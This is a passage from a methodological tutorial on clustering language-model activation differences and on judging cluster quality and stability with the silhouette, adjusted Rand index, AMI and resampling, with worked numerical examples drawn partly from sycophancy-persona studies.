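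Cutting the tree at a fixed height can work badly when the vectors have many dimensions. In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) applied average linkage with a distance threshold to 24,000 internal vectors from a robot-control model. This produced an average of about 15,700 clusters across layers and processing steps, most of them tiny. After PCA had reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions, the average fell to about 26. Wulff and colleagues attribute the fragmentation to the high dimensionality. If a count can change this much with preprocessing, it is weak evidence of how many groups the data contain.

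The shape of a dendrogram is also weak evidence of clusters, because hierarchical clustering produces a branching tree from any dataset. *Revisiting Agglomerative Clustering* illustrates this with points scattered uniformly in a circle.

### Which linkages work with cosine distance

Single, complete and average linkage need only the distances between pairs of points, so they work with cosine distance or any other measure of dissimilarity. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, for instance, uses average linkage with a distance based on how much two sets overlap.

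Ward linkage is different because it depends on variance around a centroid. The increase in the sum of squares when clusters A and B merge is

|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖c_A − c_B‖²

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of points and c_A and c_B are the centroids. This is a statement about squared Euclidean distances. If a researcher enters cosine distances as though they were Euclidean, the software will still draw a tree, but its heights will no longer measure the increase in the sum of squares. The remedy is to scale every vector to unit length and use ordinary Euclidean distance, which then depends only on direction.

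The software's formula for Ward's method is also worth checking. Murtagh and Legendre (2011) found in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* that common packages implement the method differently, and that some express the merging criterion itself differently. Two researchers who both report "Ward linkage" may therefore get different trees from the same data.

### Separating strength from kind

So far both methods have grouped the four vectors by strength. Scaling them to unit length leaves d₁ and d₃ unchanged but turns d₂ into (0.89, 0.45) and d₄ into (0.45, 0.89). Grouping by kind now gives W = 0.21, the lowest of the seven possible partitions, compared with 1.20 for grouping by strength. Hierarchical clustering with cosine distance and average linkage also groups by kind now. It merges d₁ with d₂ and d₃ with d₄, both at 0.11, and then merges the two pairs at 0.58.

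In this example, preprocessing determines whether the clusters reflect the strength or the kind of behaviour, and changing the algorithm makes no difference. Comparing the directions of the centroids can reveal clusters that differ only in strength. The strength clusters have centroids at (0.5, 0.5) and (2.25, 2.25), which point in the same direction.

Scaling works only if a stronger effect lengthens the whole difference vector. Suppose every difference contains the same fixed part, (1, 0), because the persona text is always present, plus a flattery part that varies from (0, 0.2) to (0, 2). The weakest difference is 11 degrees from the fixed part and the strongest is 63 degrees from it, so strength still affects direction after scaling. The researcher can check for this by plotting the vectors on their first few principal components, where the differences in this example would lie along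 a line or arc.

### Spherical k-means

Spherical k-means replaces Euclidean distance with cosine similarity. It scales every vector to unit length, assigns each to the centroid with which it has the highest cosine, and updates each centroid by averaging its vectors and scaling the average to unit length. The algorithm tries to maximise the sum of the cosines between vectors and their centroids (*Mixture of von Mises-Fisher distribution with sparse prototypes*, 2022). For the four vectors, this sum is 3.89 when they are grouped by kind and 3.31 when they are grouped by strength, out of a possible 4.

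Ordinary k-means on unit vectors often gives nearly the same clusters as spherical k-means. The results can differ when one cluster is more scattered than another, because averaging scattered unit vectors gives a shorter centroid, which only spherical k-means rescales to unit length.

Spherical k-means corresponds to a special case of a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions, in which all clusters have the same concentration and the same expected share of the data (*Goodness-of-Fit and Clustering of Spherical Data*, 2024). These distributions are roughly bell curves on a sphere. Each has a mean direction and a concentration κ, with κ = 0 meaning that the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere. A tight mode found in 5% of prompts next to a diffuse one found in 95% would violate the assumptions of equal concentration and equal share.

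### Spectral clustering and HDBSCAN

Spectral clustering treats a cluster as a set of points connected through near neighbours, so it can keep together a curved group that k-means would split. The algorithm, described in von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007), first builds a graph that links similar points, for example each point to its ten nearest neighbours. It then computes the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each point's total link weight on the diagonal and the negative of each link's weight elsewhere. The k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give every point k new coordinates, which k-means then clusters. In the basic version, if the graph has k separate pieces, all points in a piece get the same coordinates and the k-means step is trivial. As with ordinary k-means, the researcher has to choose k, and every point gets a cluster. The result also depends on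 the graph. Jain and colleagues found that spectral clustering failed to separate their three sycophancy personas and the neutral persona cleanly at layer 18 of Gemma 2, although k-means separated them perfectly. They attribute the failure to ambiguous links around the neutral persona in the graph.

HDBSCAN treats a cluster as a dense region surrounded by sparser ones. McInnes and Healy explain that it first measures the distance from each point to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour, which is larger where points are sparse. It then redefines the distance between two points as the largest of their ordinary distance and their two neighbour distances. This pushes isolated points farther from other points, which reduces chaining when the algorithm applies single linkage. It then discards branches with fewer points than a minimum size, keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities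 and labels the remaining points as noise. The researcher sets the minimum size instead of k. HDBSCAN can leave points out, which makes it useful for exploring data that may have no clusters, but it can also merge real groups if the region between them is dense enough. At layer 22 in the sycophancy study, it merged two of the personas, one that agrees out of warmth and one that agrees to avoid conflict. Jain and colleagues explain that the groups had spread out and moved closer together, so they shared one density peak.

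### The silhouette

The silhouette, which Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, measures how well each point fits its cluster:

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

Here a(i) is the average distance from point i to the other points in its cluster, and b(i) is the smallest average distance from i to the points in any one other cluster. A point alone in its cluster gets a score of 0 by convention, and the score for a partition is the average over all points.

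When the researcher groups the unscaled vectors by strength, a for d₁ is its distance to d₃, 1.41, and b is the mean of its distances to d₂ and d₄, (2.50 + 3.04) / 2 = 2.77. This gives s = (2.77 − 1.41) / 2.77 = 0.49. If the researcher groups the same vectors by kind, a becomes 2.50 and b becomes 2.23, so s falls to −0.11. The score is negative because d₁ is closer on average to the other cluster than to its own.

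The silhouette score depends on the distance measure as well as the partition. If we scale the vectors to unit length and group them by kind, d₁ scores 0.63 with Euclidean distance but 0.86 with cosine distance, even though the clusters are the same. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same measure and similar preprocessing.

Silhouettes also tend to be low in spaces with many dimensions, even for well-separated clusters. Suppose two round clusters in 1,000 dimensions have centroids as far apart as two typical points in the same cluster. Noise in all the other dimensions keeps points in the same cluster far apart, so b is only √2 times a, and the silhouette is about 0.29. Along the line between the centroids, the clusters are about 45 standard deviations apart and do not overlap. This may be why Jain and colleagues report a best silhouette of only 0.365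 at layer 18, where k-means recovered the personas perfectly.

### Clustering individual differences or mean directions

The points to be clustered can be individual differences, one for each prompt pair, or mean directions, one for each category of behaviour. There are usually hundreds of individual differences or more, but there may be only a dozen mean directions. Joad and colleagues, for example, clustered eleven refusal directions.

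Clustering individual activation differences can reveal groups that nobody had defined in advance. Suppose half of the differences in each of two named categories of sycophancy are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). Clustering the individual vectors finds two groups, each containing prompts from both categories. Both categories have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), so clustering the means would make them look like a single kind of behaviour. Averaging removes the variation within a category, so no analysis of the means can split it.

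Mean directions are better for finding which known categories resemble each other. They are less noisy than individual differences, and a dendrogram with a dozen labelled leaves is easy to read. But a dozen points are too few to show whether sparse regions separate the groups, so HDBSCAN would be of little use. To test whether the tree is reliable, the researcher has to resample the prompts behind each mean and recompute the directions.

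Clustering can also be used to look for faulty prompts. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computes five directions for each concept, one per pair of instructions, each averaged over 100 questions. It then keeps the largest set in which every two directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7, and averages only those. This resembles complete linkage, which also requires all members of a cluster to be near each other. A small pilot test favoured the filtered average in only 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept, so disagreement between directions did not reliably mean that one of them was bad.

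After clustering individual differences, the researcher can average the vectors in each cluster to get a steering direction. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) forms its clusters after PCA but computes the steering vectors in the original space, so the vectors keep components that PCA discarded. Reading the prompts behind a cluster's most typical members also helps the researcher interpret it. The medoid, the member most similar on average to the others, is a good place to start.

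*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) clusters features instead of examples. It compares preferred and rejected responses to the same prompts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. It then groups features whose differences between the two responses rise and fall together across the data. One prompt can involve several of these clusters, so they do not divide the prompts into modes.

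## Measuring agreement between clusterings with the adjusted Rand index

K-means split the four example vectors by strength before scaling and by kind afterwards. With hundreds of vectors, two clusterings will usually agree on some points and disagree on others, so the researcher needs to measure how much they agree. Comparing cluster numbers doesn't work because they are arbitrary, and cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 2 in the next. The usual solution is to compare pairs of points, since whether two points share a cluster doesn't depend on how the clusters are numbered.

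### Counting pairs

The Rand index, which Rand proposed in 1971, is the share of all pairs on which two partitions agree. They agree on a pair if both join it (put the two points in the same cluster) or both separate it. Suppose two partitions of 100 difference vectors overlap as follows:

| | Second partition, cluster 1 | Second partition, cluster 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partition, cluster 1 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
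| First partition, cluster 2 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

This is called a contingency table. A group of m points contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the 100 points form 4,950 pairs. Both partitions put two points in the same cluster if the points share a cell. The cells contain 990, 10, 45 and 780 such pairs, or 1,825 in total. The first partition puts 2,450 pairs together and the second puts 2,475 together. So 625 pairs are together only in the first partition, 650 are together only in the second, and the remaining 1,850 are separated in both. The Rand index is (1,825 + 1,850) / 4,950 = 0.74. If we match each cluster to its closest counterpart, 85% of the points are in matching clusters.

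A score of 0.74 sounds high, but two unrelated partitions with these cluster sizes would average 0.50. The chance level rises with the number of clusters, because most pairs then fall in different clusters whatever the partition. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, give an approximation for two random partitions of a large dataset into k clusters each:

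expected Rand index ≈ (1/k)² + (1 − 1/k)²

If two clusterings assign items independently and at random to equally likely clusters, their expected Rand index is 0.50 with two clusters each, 0.82 with ten and 0.96 with fifty. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, conclude that the Rand index will usually be between 0.70 and 1.00, largely because of pairs of items that both clusterings put in different clusters.

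### Correcting for chance

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) removes the agreement expected by chance. The now-standard version, from Hubert and Arabie (1985), models chance by shuffling points among clusters at random while keeping the cluster sizes of both partitions fixed. The table's row and column totals (the margins) therefore stay the same, while its four cells vary.

Let M be the number of pairs, P the number that the first partition joins, Q the number that the second joins and T the number that both join. A shuffle treats all pairs alike, so the second partition joins any pair with probability Q/M. The first partition joins P pairs, so the expected number that both join is PQ/M. In the example this is 2,450 × 2,475 / 4,950 = 1,225.

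The ARI divides the excess over this expected number by the largest excess possible:

ARI = (T − PQ/M) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/M)

The maximum in the denominator is the average of P and Q, here 2,462.5. T can reach it only when the two partitions are identical. The result is

ARI = (1,825 − 1,225) / (2,462.5 − 1,225) = 600 / 1,237.5 ≈ 0.48

Correcting the Rand index directly gives the same answer, (0.742 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.48, because the Rand index depends only on T when the cluster sizes are fixed.

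Identical partitions have an ARI of 1, and random ones have an ARI of 0 on average. If the two partitions have different cluster sizes, the highest possible ARI is below 1. For example, it is 0.81 when one partition has clusters of 50 and 50 and the other has clusters of 55 and 45.

Negative values mean less agreement than chance would produce on average. Grouping the four example vectors by strength joins d₁ with d₃ and d₂ with d₄, while grouping them by kind joins d₁ with d₂ and d₃ with d₄. Each partition joins two of the six pairs, and no pair is the same. So T = 0, the expected number is 2 × 2 / 6 ≈ 0.67, and

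ARI = (0 − 0.67) / (2 − 0.67) = −0.5

This value could easily arise by chance, because four points can form two pairs in only three ways. A random shuffle gives an ARI of 1 a third of the time and −0.5 the rest of the time, which averages to zero. With so few points, a single ARI is weak evidence of agreement. A researcher who clusters a dozen mean directions should shuffle the labels many times and count how often the shuffled ARI reaches the observed value.

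### Recovering labels and reproducing a result

Researchers use the ARI to answer two different questions, and if they report only "an ARI of 0.9", it may be unclear which one they mean.

To test whether the clusters recover known categories, the researcher compares the partition with labels that the algorithm did not see, such as the persona in each prompt. Jain and colleagues' k-means partition at layer 18, for example, has an ARI of 1 with their persona labels.

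The other question is whether the result is reproducible. To test this, the researcher compares two partitions that both came from clustering, perhaps with different seeds, samples, layers or methods. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) did this with GPT-2's token embeddings. Nair and Oh grouped the vocabulary with k-means for several values of k between 20 and 1,000, ran the algorithm five times for each k, and computed the ARI for each pair of runs. Agreement fell as k rose, but they describe all the values as far above zero.

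An adjusted Rand index above zero is weak evidence that clusters are reproducible, because the chance correction assumes the two partitions are unrelated. Two runs of one algorithm on the same vectors are related, and can agree closely even if the data form one continuous cloud. *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* (2020) criticises the standard correction for this assumption, for fixing the cluster sizes and for neglecting random sampling. It proposes a version based on the multinomial distribution.

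A partition can be reproducible but unrelated to the labels. For example, if k-means splits the difference vectors by the prompts' answer letters on every run, and the researcher assigned those letters at random, the runs will have an ARI of 1 with each other but about 0 with labels for the type of sycophancy.

Good agreement with the labels doesn't guarantee reproducibility either. Suppose the labels divide 100 points into two groups of 50, and each of two runs puts five points from each group in the wrong cluster. Each run has an ARI of 0.64 with the labels. If the two runs misplace different points, their ARI with each other is only 0.35. Two runs are guaranteed to match each other exactly only if both match the labels exactly.

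A low ARI with the labels may mean that the clustering failed, or that it found groups that cut across the researcher's categories. A dataset with only one condition and many situations may have no labels for the behaviour, in which case the ARI can only be used to compare clusterings with each other.

### No value is good in general

The same ARI can reflect different amounts of disagreement, so a fixed cutoff such as 0.8 is not a reliable test of "good" agreement. *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance* (2019) points out that it's hard to say what an ARI of 0.78 means. An ARI of 0.82 for one pair of partitions also doesn't necessarily indicate closer agreement than 0.73 for another, because the two pairs may have different chance levels.

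Unequal cluster sizes can lower the ARI even when the Rand index stays the same. In a second example with 100 points, the contingency table is [[80, 10], [5, 5]], so the first partition has clusters of 90 and 10. As in the first example, 85% of the points agree after matching and the Rand index is 0.74, but the ARI is 0.25 instead of 0.48. Two partitions that each contain one very large cluster will join many of the same pairs by chance, so the correction is larger. The contingency table, or at least the cluster sizes, should therefore accompany the score.

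### Large clusters dominate

The number of pairs in a cluster grows roughly with the square of its size, so a cluster twice as large counts about four times as much in the ARI. Warrens and van der Hoef give an example with 56 points in clusters of 20, 20, 8 and 8. The ARI is 0.90 when two partitions agree perfectly on the large clusters but mix the two small ones evenly, and 0.36 when they agree on the small clusters but mix the large ones.

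An overall ARI of 0.90 could hide the failure that matters most to a researcher looking for a rare mode. Warrens and van der Hoef recommend also reporting a separate score for each cluster, which is the share of the cluster's pairs that are also together in the other partition, corrected for chance as in the ARI. In their first example, the large clusters score 1.00 and the small ones 0.20. The ARI averages these scores, weighted by the number of pairs. A plain average would be 0.60 in the first example and 0.63 in the second, so it would barely distinguish the two failures.

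They also compared a k-means partition of 336 bacterial proteins with eight known classes. The ARI was 0.73, even though k-means separated the two proteins in each of the two smallest classes, giving each class a score of −0.47. These classes had little effect on the ARI because together they made up less than 0.2% of the weight.

### The choice of chance model

Keeping the cluster sizes fixed is an assumption about random partitions that doesn't hold for k-means, which fixes only the number of clusters. Gates and Ahn ran k-means 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits and found that almost every run produced different cluster sizes. They propose a baseline that instead averages over all partitions with the same number of clusters. For comparisons with known labels, they hold the labels fixed and randomise only the clustering.

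This choice can change the conclusion. On the digits, the standard ARI was consistently higher than Gates and Ahn's version, and the two versions ranked most of the runs differently. Gates and Ahn also applied hierarchical clustering to 35 cancer datasets. In seven of them, the clustering scored above chance on the standard ARI but below chance on their version, and in three the reverse happened. Some of these disagreements occurred even when the standard ARI was above 0.4.

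Their alternative baseline takes little account of partitions that are naturally uneven, because almost all ways of dividing many points into k clusters give clusters of nearly equal size. For the table with clusters of 90 and 10, it raises the score from 0.25 to 0.48, but two unrelated partitions with clusters of these sizes would average about 0.4 with this baseline. The standard ARI is therefore the safer default when one mode may be much rarer than another. Gates and Ahn suggest that other probability distributions might represent real clusterings better, and they ask researchers to justify whichever baseline they use.

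### Different numbers of clusters and unassigned points

The ARI can compare partitions with different numbers of clusters, but it falls below 1 even when one partition only subdivides the other's clusters. For example, if one partition has two clusters of 50 points and the other splits one of those clusters into two of 25, the ARI is 0.75.

The ARI is the harmonic mean of two one-way scores, and looking at them separately can show how two partitions differ. One measures how many of the pairs joined in the finer partition are also joined in the coarser one, and the other measures the reverse, both corrected for chance. Here they are 1.00 and 0.60. In the protein example, k-means used only four clusters for eight classes, and it scored 0.83 for keeping classes together but only 0.65 for keeping different classes apart.

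Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015) warn in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* that, with some comparison measures, searching many partitions for the one closest to a set of labels is more likely to select one with many clusters. Dividing the excess over chance by its standard deviation reduces this bias for information-theoretic measures when the dataset is small.

HDBSCAN raises a different difficulty because it leaves some points unassigned, while the ARI needs every point to have a cluster. Imagine two labelled groups of 50, from which HDBSCAN finds two pure clusters of 30 and labels the other 40 points as noise. There are three common-sense ways to score this:

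- Leaving out the noise points gives an ARI of 1.00, but on only 60% of the data.
- Treating each noise point as its own cluster gives 0.36.
- Treating all the noise points as one cluster gives 0.35.

Treating the noise points as one cluster is hard to defend, because HDBSCAN never grouped them together. Leaving them out is informative if the researcher also reports the share of points left out. Otherwise, an algorithm could score highly by assigning only the easiest points. When comparing two HDBSCAN runs, it also helps to report how often they label the same points as noise.

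### Adjusted mutual information

Adjusted mutual information (AMI), which Vinh, Epps and Bailey introduced in 2009 and developed further in 2010, measures how much knowing a point's cluster in one partition reduces uncertainty about its cluster in the other. The uncertainty in a partition is its entropy:

H = −Σᵢ (aᵢ/n) log(aᵢ/n)

Here aᵢ is the size of cluster i and n is the number of points. The mutual information, MI, is the sum of the two partitions' entropies minus the entropy of the cells in the contingency table. The AMI corrects it for chance with the same fixed cluster sizes as the standard ARI:

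AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (maximum MI − expected MI)

In the first example with 100 points, the entropies are 0.693 and 0.688 using natural logarithms, and the mutual information is 0.275, compared with about 0.005 expected by chance. Taking the average of the two entropies as the maximum gives an AMI of about 0.39, compared with an ARI of 0.48. Other maximums are also in use and give different values, so a paper should state its choice. The correction for chance matters because normalised mutual information, which divides by the maximum without subtracting the chance level, rises with the number of clusters even when the partitions are random.

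Romano and colleagues derive both the ARI and the AMI from a general form of entropy with a parameter q. Setting q = 2 gives the ARI, and the limit as q approaches 1 gives the AMI. They recommend the ARI when the reference partition has large clusters of equal size, and the AMI when it is unbalanced and has small clusters.

In Warrens and van der Hoef's two examples with 56 points, the AMI is about 0.83 when the small clusters are mixed and 0.59 when the large ones are. The ARI is 0.90 and 0.36 in the same cases, so the AMI depends more on the small clusters than the ARI does, but still mostly on the large ones. If a dataset combines several personas with the same situations, the labels define groups of equal size, so the ARI is a sensible choice. In a search for a mode that might appear in only 5% of prompts, the AMI is preferable, though the separate score for that cluster will be more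 informative than either index.

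## Repeating the clustering with new seeds, samples, layers and methods

An ARI is hard to interpret without knowing what changed between the two clusterings. Two k-means runs that differ only in their random seed should agree closely, but close agreement between clusterings from two different models would be surprising. The table lists six changes a researcher can make, from mildest to most severe.

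| What changes | What agreement suggests |
|---|---|
| Random seed | The algorithm reaches the same solution from different starting points |
| Sample of situations | The partition doesn't depend on which situations the researcher used |
| Wording of the template | It doesn't depend on one phrasing of the condition |
| Algorithm and distance | It doesn't depend on one definition of a cluster |
| Layer and token position | It doesn't depend on where the researcher recorded the activations |
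| Model | It isn't peculiar to one model |

### New seeds

To test the optimiser, the researcher runs the algorithm many times, for example 50, on the same vectors with different seeds and computes the ARI for each of the 1,225 pairs of runs. Recording W, the within-cluster sum of squares, for every run helps explain any disagreement. If the runs that disagree also have different values of W, some stopped at poor local optima, and more restarts should help. If very different partitions have nearly the same W, several solutions fit the data about equally well, and more restarts won't show which is right.

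The average ARI can mislead, so the researcher should look at all the values. Suppose the data contain two well-separated groups of equal size and k is 3. K-means has to split one of the groups, and about half of the runs will split the first and half the second. (*Clustering stability*, a review of the theory by von Luxburg (2010), describes a proof of this by Bubeck and colleagues for two bell curves on a line, provided the starting points cover both.) Two runs that split the same group have an ARI of about 1, and two that split different groups have an ARI of about 0.46. The average is 0.73, although no pair of runs has an ARI close to that.

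If each run keeps the best of many restarts, perhaps a hundred, nearly all runs will end at the same partition, so an ARI close to 1 across seeds shows only that there were enough restarts. Hierarchical clustering has no random start and, apart from ties, gives the same tree every time, so its perfect agreement across seeds is not evidence that the clusters are robust.

### New samples of situations

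A stricter test uses new data. Few researchers can collect a second dataset, but they can divide the one they have:

1. Assign whole situations at random to half A or half B, with all their conditions and rewordings.
2. Preprocess and cluster half A.
3. Apply the preprocessing from A to the vectors in B, and assign each one to the nearest centroid from A.
4. Preprocess and cluster half B from scratch, without using anything from A.
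5. Compute the ARI between the two partitions of B.
6. Swap the halves, then repeat with many other random divisions.

The comparison needs step 3 because the two halves share no points. Von Luxburg calls assignment to the nearest centre a natural way to extend a k-means partition to new points. For other algorithms, the researcher can train a classifier on the clusters in A and use it to predict clusters for the points in B, but she warns that it's unclear what bias this introduces. Prediction strength, a method for choosing k, is based on the same kind of comparison.

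Repeating the split makes the result depend less on one lucky division of the data, but it adds no new situations. Splitting also halves the data. If a mode appears in 1% of 948 situations, each half contains only about five examples of it, and failing to find it again may just mean the sample was too small.

The bootstrap keeps the original sample size by drawing situations with replacement. A bootstrap sample of 948 draws contains about 600 different situations, some of them several times. Copies of the same situation have a distance of zero from each other, which can create artificial dense spots for HDBSCAN or early merges in hierarchical clustering. For those methods, subsampling without replacement is safer.

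Von Luxburg explains that changing the data too much may destroy the structure the researcher is looking for, while changing it too little makes the result trivially stable. For example, two random subsamples that each contain 90% of the situations share about 90% of their members, so their clusterings would agree closely almost regardless of the data. She also lists perturbations that keep every data point, such as adding random noise or clustering different random projections of the data. For activation differences, it is also useful to leave out a random half of the dimensions in each run. Clusters that depend on one rogue dimension will then disappear in about half of the runs.

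### A separate score for each cluster

One cluster may come back in every resample while the others change. Hennig's (2007) method detects this by scoring each cluster of the original partition separately. It uses the Jaccard similarity between two sets, the number of points they share divided by the number of points in either:

J(C, D) = |C ∩ D| / |C ∪ D|

The researcher clusters a resample of the data and, for each original cluster, finds the new cluster with the highest Jaccard similarity to it, counting only points in the resample. The researcher repeats this over many resamples and scores each original cluster by the average of its highest similarities.

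Suppose the original partition of 100 points has one cluster of 50 and two of 25. In the new clustering, the large cluster is unchanged, but the other two have swapped about half of their members, so that each new cluster contains 13 points from one and 12 from the other. The large cluster scores 1.00 and the small ones score 13/37, or 0.35. The clustering reliably recovers the group of 50 but divides the remaining points almost arbitrarily. The ARI for the whole partition is 0.73, which could be mistaken for moderate stability in all three clusters.

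Hennig treats a cluster as dissolved in a resample if its highest Jaccard similarity with any new cluster is 0.5 or less. Above 0.5, the points shared by the original and new clusters make up more than half of each. But Jaccard similarity isn't corrected for chance, so large clusters score highly even without any structure. A cluster with 90% of the points would have a similarity of about 0.82 with a random set of the same size. If a dataset has one dominant mode and one rare one, the rare mode's score is therefore more informative.

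### Consensus clustering

Consensus clustering applies the same idea to pairs of points. Monti, Tamayo and colleagues introduced it in *Consensus Clustering* (2003) to find classes in gene expression data, which record how active thousands of genes are in each tissue sample. The researcher clusters many resamples of the data and builds a consensus matrix with one row and one column per data point. Of the runs that included both points, each entry gives the share that put them in the same cluster.

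Bioconductor's *M3C*, the guide to a software package for genetics, explains that every entry in the consensus matrix would be 0 or 1 if the partition never changed. Intermediate values show which points switch clusters between runs. For difference vectors, the researcher can sort the situations by cluster, plot the matrix and read the prompts whose entries are near 0.5. The model's responses to these prompts may mix two modes, or the prompts may lie in the middle of a continuum that the algorithm has divided.

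The consensus matrix also gives a summary score for each k. Șenbabaoğlu and colleagues proposed one such score in 2014, the proportion of ambiguous clustering (PAC), which is the share of pairs whose entries are neither near 0 nor near 1. According to the guide, PAC is biased towards larger values of k. This may be partly for the same reason as with the unadjusted Rand index, because pairs of points that are apart in every run have entries close to 0 and so count as unambiguous.

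### New wording, algorithms and distances

To test whether the clusters depend on the persona's wording, the researcher writes the persona in, say, ten ways that keep its meaning and clusters the activation differences for each version separately. Every version uses the same situations, so the researcher can compare the partitions directly using the ARI.

Reusing one version's centroids on another can fail because each version adds its own constant to all of its differences. This shift can leave every vector closest to the same centroid, which would make the ARI 0 even if the two versions had identical groups. Subtracting each version's mean difference before assigning vectors to centroids prevents this.

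Changing the algorithm tests whether the groups appear only under one definition of a cluster. K-means and Ward linkage use similar criteria, so they often agree even on data without gaps between groups. Agreement between k-means and HDBSCAN is stronger evidence because their criteria differ.

Clusters can reflect real features of the data even when methods disagree. In the four example vectors, the strength and the kind of behaviour were both real features, and the choice of distance determined which one the clusters followed. As with layers, the researcher should choose the methods in advance and report all of them.

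### New layers, token positions and models

Researchers often report that clusters found at one layer also appear at the next. This is weak evidence, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so most of the difference vector carries over as well:

d(layer 18) = d(layer 17) + difference in what layer 18 added

If each layer adds a component to the difference vector that is orthogonal to everything before it and one fifth as long as the original difference, the vectors at neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and those ten layers apart have a similarity of 0.85. Clusters that came from the answer letter or the prompt length would persist across layers just as well as clusters that came from the behaviour.

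Comparing layers is more useful for finding where a partition begins and ends. Groups that are already present in the first few layers probably reflect the words of the prompt, but if they appear in the middle of the model, some computation there has produced or amplified them. The researcher can cluster every fifth layer, for example, and tabulate the ARI for all pairs of layers. A block of layers that agree counts as roughly one result rather than one per layer.

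Changing the token position is a more severe test, because the activation at the last token of the prompt is not added into the activation at the first token of the reply, although attention may copy information from one to the other. If the same situations group together at both positions, the grouping is less likely to come from the embedding or formatting of one token. If the grouping appears only at the last prompt token, it may reflect how the model reads the instruction but not how it writes the reply.

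Researchers cannot transfer centroids to another model, because the two models' activations have different dimensions and no common axes. But the situations are the same, so researchers can cluster the differences in each model separately and compute the ARI between the two groupings of situations. It's best to choose the layers beforehand, for example at the same fraction of each model's depth. Low agreement doesn't refute the result in the first model, which may have modes of its own. High agreement makes it unlikely that the clusters are a quirk of one training run, but they could still be an artefact of wording, since both models receive the same prompts and were probably trained on similar text.

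### Two studies of model reasoning

Published studies usually run only some of these tests. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) clustered problems that language models had failed to solve. They represented each problem by three numbers calculated from the models' token probabilities, not their activations. These numbers described how much and where a model's choices changed after fine-tuning.

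They used k-means with k = 4, starting from four centroids derived from hand-written rules. To check whether the clusters depended on those starting points, they ran k-means again from 50 random initialisations on the same 1,625 problems, which came from models in the Qwen3 family, and matched each run's clusters to the originals. Then they took 251 failed problems from a different model, a small version of Qwen2.5-Math trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and assigned each one to the nearest cluster.

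In the original clustering, which used a hand-picked start, 82.9% of the new model's failures fell into a single cluster. The same cluster was dominant in 42 of the 50 runs with random starts. Its share averaged 79.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points and a range of 71.3% to 82.1%. The main finding, that most of this model's failures are of one kind, is therefore fairly robust, although the hand-picked start gave a slightly higher share than any random one.

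This test is stricter than changing the seed alone, because it also transfers the centroids to new data. But it follows only the largest cluster for one model. The other three clusters could have exchanged many of their members without affecting the count of 42. An ARI between the partitions, or a Jaccard score for each cluster, would show whether they did. Comparing W between the eight runs that disagreed and the other 42 would show whether those eight were poor local optima.

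Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, clustered activations rather than activation differences. They recorded the residual stream at layer 17 of Microsoft's Phi-4 for every token of its written reasoning and applied k-means with k = 50. One task was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Many of the clusters were easy to interpret, such as one containing tokens where the model chose the nearest city as its next stop.

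To test the effect of sample size, they fitted the clusters to between 1 and 50 responses and compared the assignments using the ARI and the AMI, averaged over 100 responses. They describe the consistency as high for clusterings fitted to at least five responses. Five is a small number of independent units, but each response contains many tokens, and responses to one type of problem contain similar steps.

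For each clustering, they also counted how often each cluster occurred in each response, then calculated how much every two responses differed in these counts. The tables of differences from different clusterings had a correlation of at least 0.96, even when one clustering was fitted to a single response. The correlation was 0.9945 between clusterings fitted to 5 responses and those fitted to 25 or 50.

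These correlations are weaker evidence of robust clusters than they look. The tables for k = 50 and k = 100 also had a correlation above 0.98, even though a partition into 50 clusters cannot be the same as one into 100. The overall pattern of similarity between responses stays the same, but many different partitions would preserve it. Tables from layers 10 to 25 were also highly correlated, as expected from a residual stream that carries its content forward, while layers 30 to 40 formed a separate group. Clusters from the middle layers distinguished strategies for solving the problem, and those from the later layers mainly separated Phi-4 from a version fine-tuned for reasoning.

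Besides checking stability, Lippl and colleagues derived vectors from some of the clusters and added them to the model's activations. The vector for the nearest-city cluster raised the share of routes built that way by 56% over the baseline, at the best layer and strength they tried. At layer 17, with a fixed strength that generally worked well, the increase was only 0.7%. They suggest that this step is easier to induce at slightly earlier layers.

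### Stable partitions of data without clusters

A partition can pass many of these tests even when the data contain no clusters. Suppose 948 difference vectors come from a single bell-shaped cloud in two dimensions that is three times as long as it is wide. The long axis might represent how strongly the persona affects the model. From almost any starting point, k-means with k = 2 cuts the cloud across the middle of its long axis.

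Clustering new samples doesn't reveal the problem either. If the researcher splits the situations in half and clusters each half, on average about 3.4% of the points will lie between the two cuts, giving an ARI of about 0.87. With four times as many situations, only about 1.7% would lie between them and the ARI would rise to 0.93, so more data would make the two non-existent clusters look more reliable.

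If the cloud is round instead, every direction for the cut is equally good, so each new sample gives a different cut, and the ARI between samples averages only about 0.33. Neither cloud has clusters, so the first cloud's fairly stable partition comes entirely from its shape.

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved a general version of this in 2006 for an idealised k-means that always finds the partition with the lowest W. If the underlying distribution has exactly one best partition for a given k, the disagreement between samples shrinks to zero as the samples grow. If several partitions tie for best, for example because the distribution is symmetric, some disagreement remains however large the samples are. Both results hold whether or not k matches the number of real clusters. Since real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, the idealised algorithm would be stable for every k given enough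 data.

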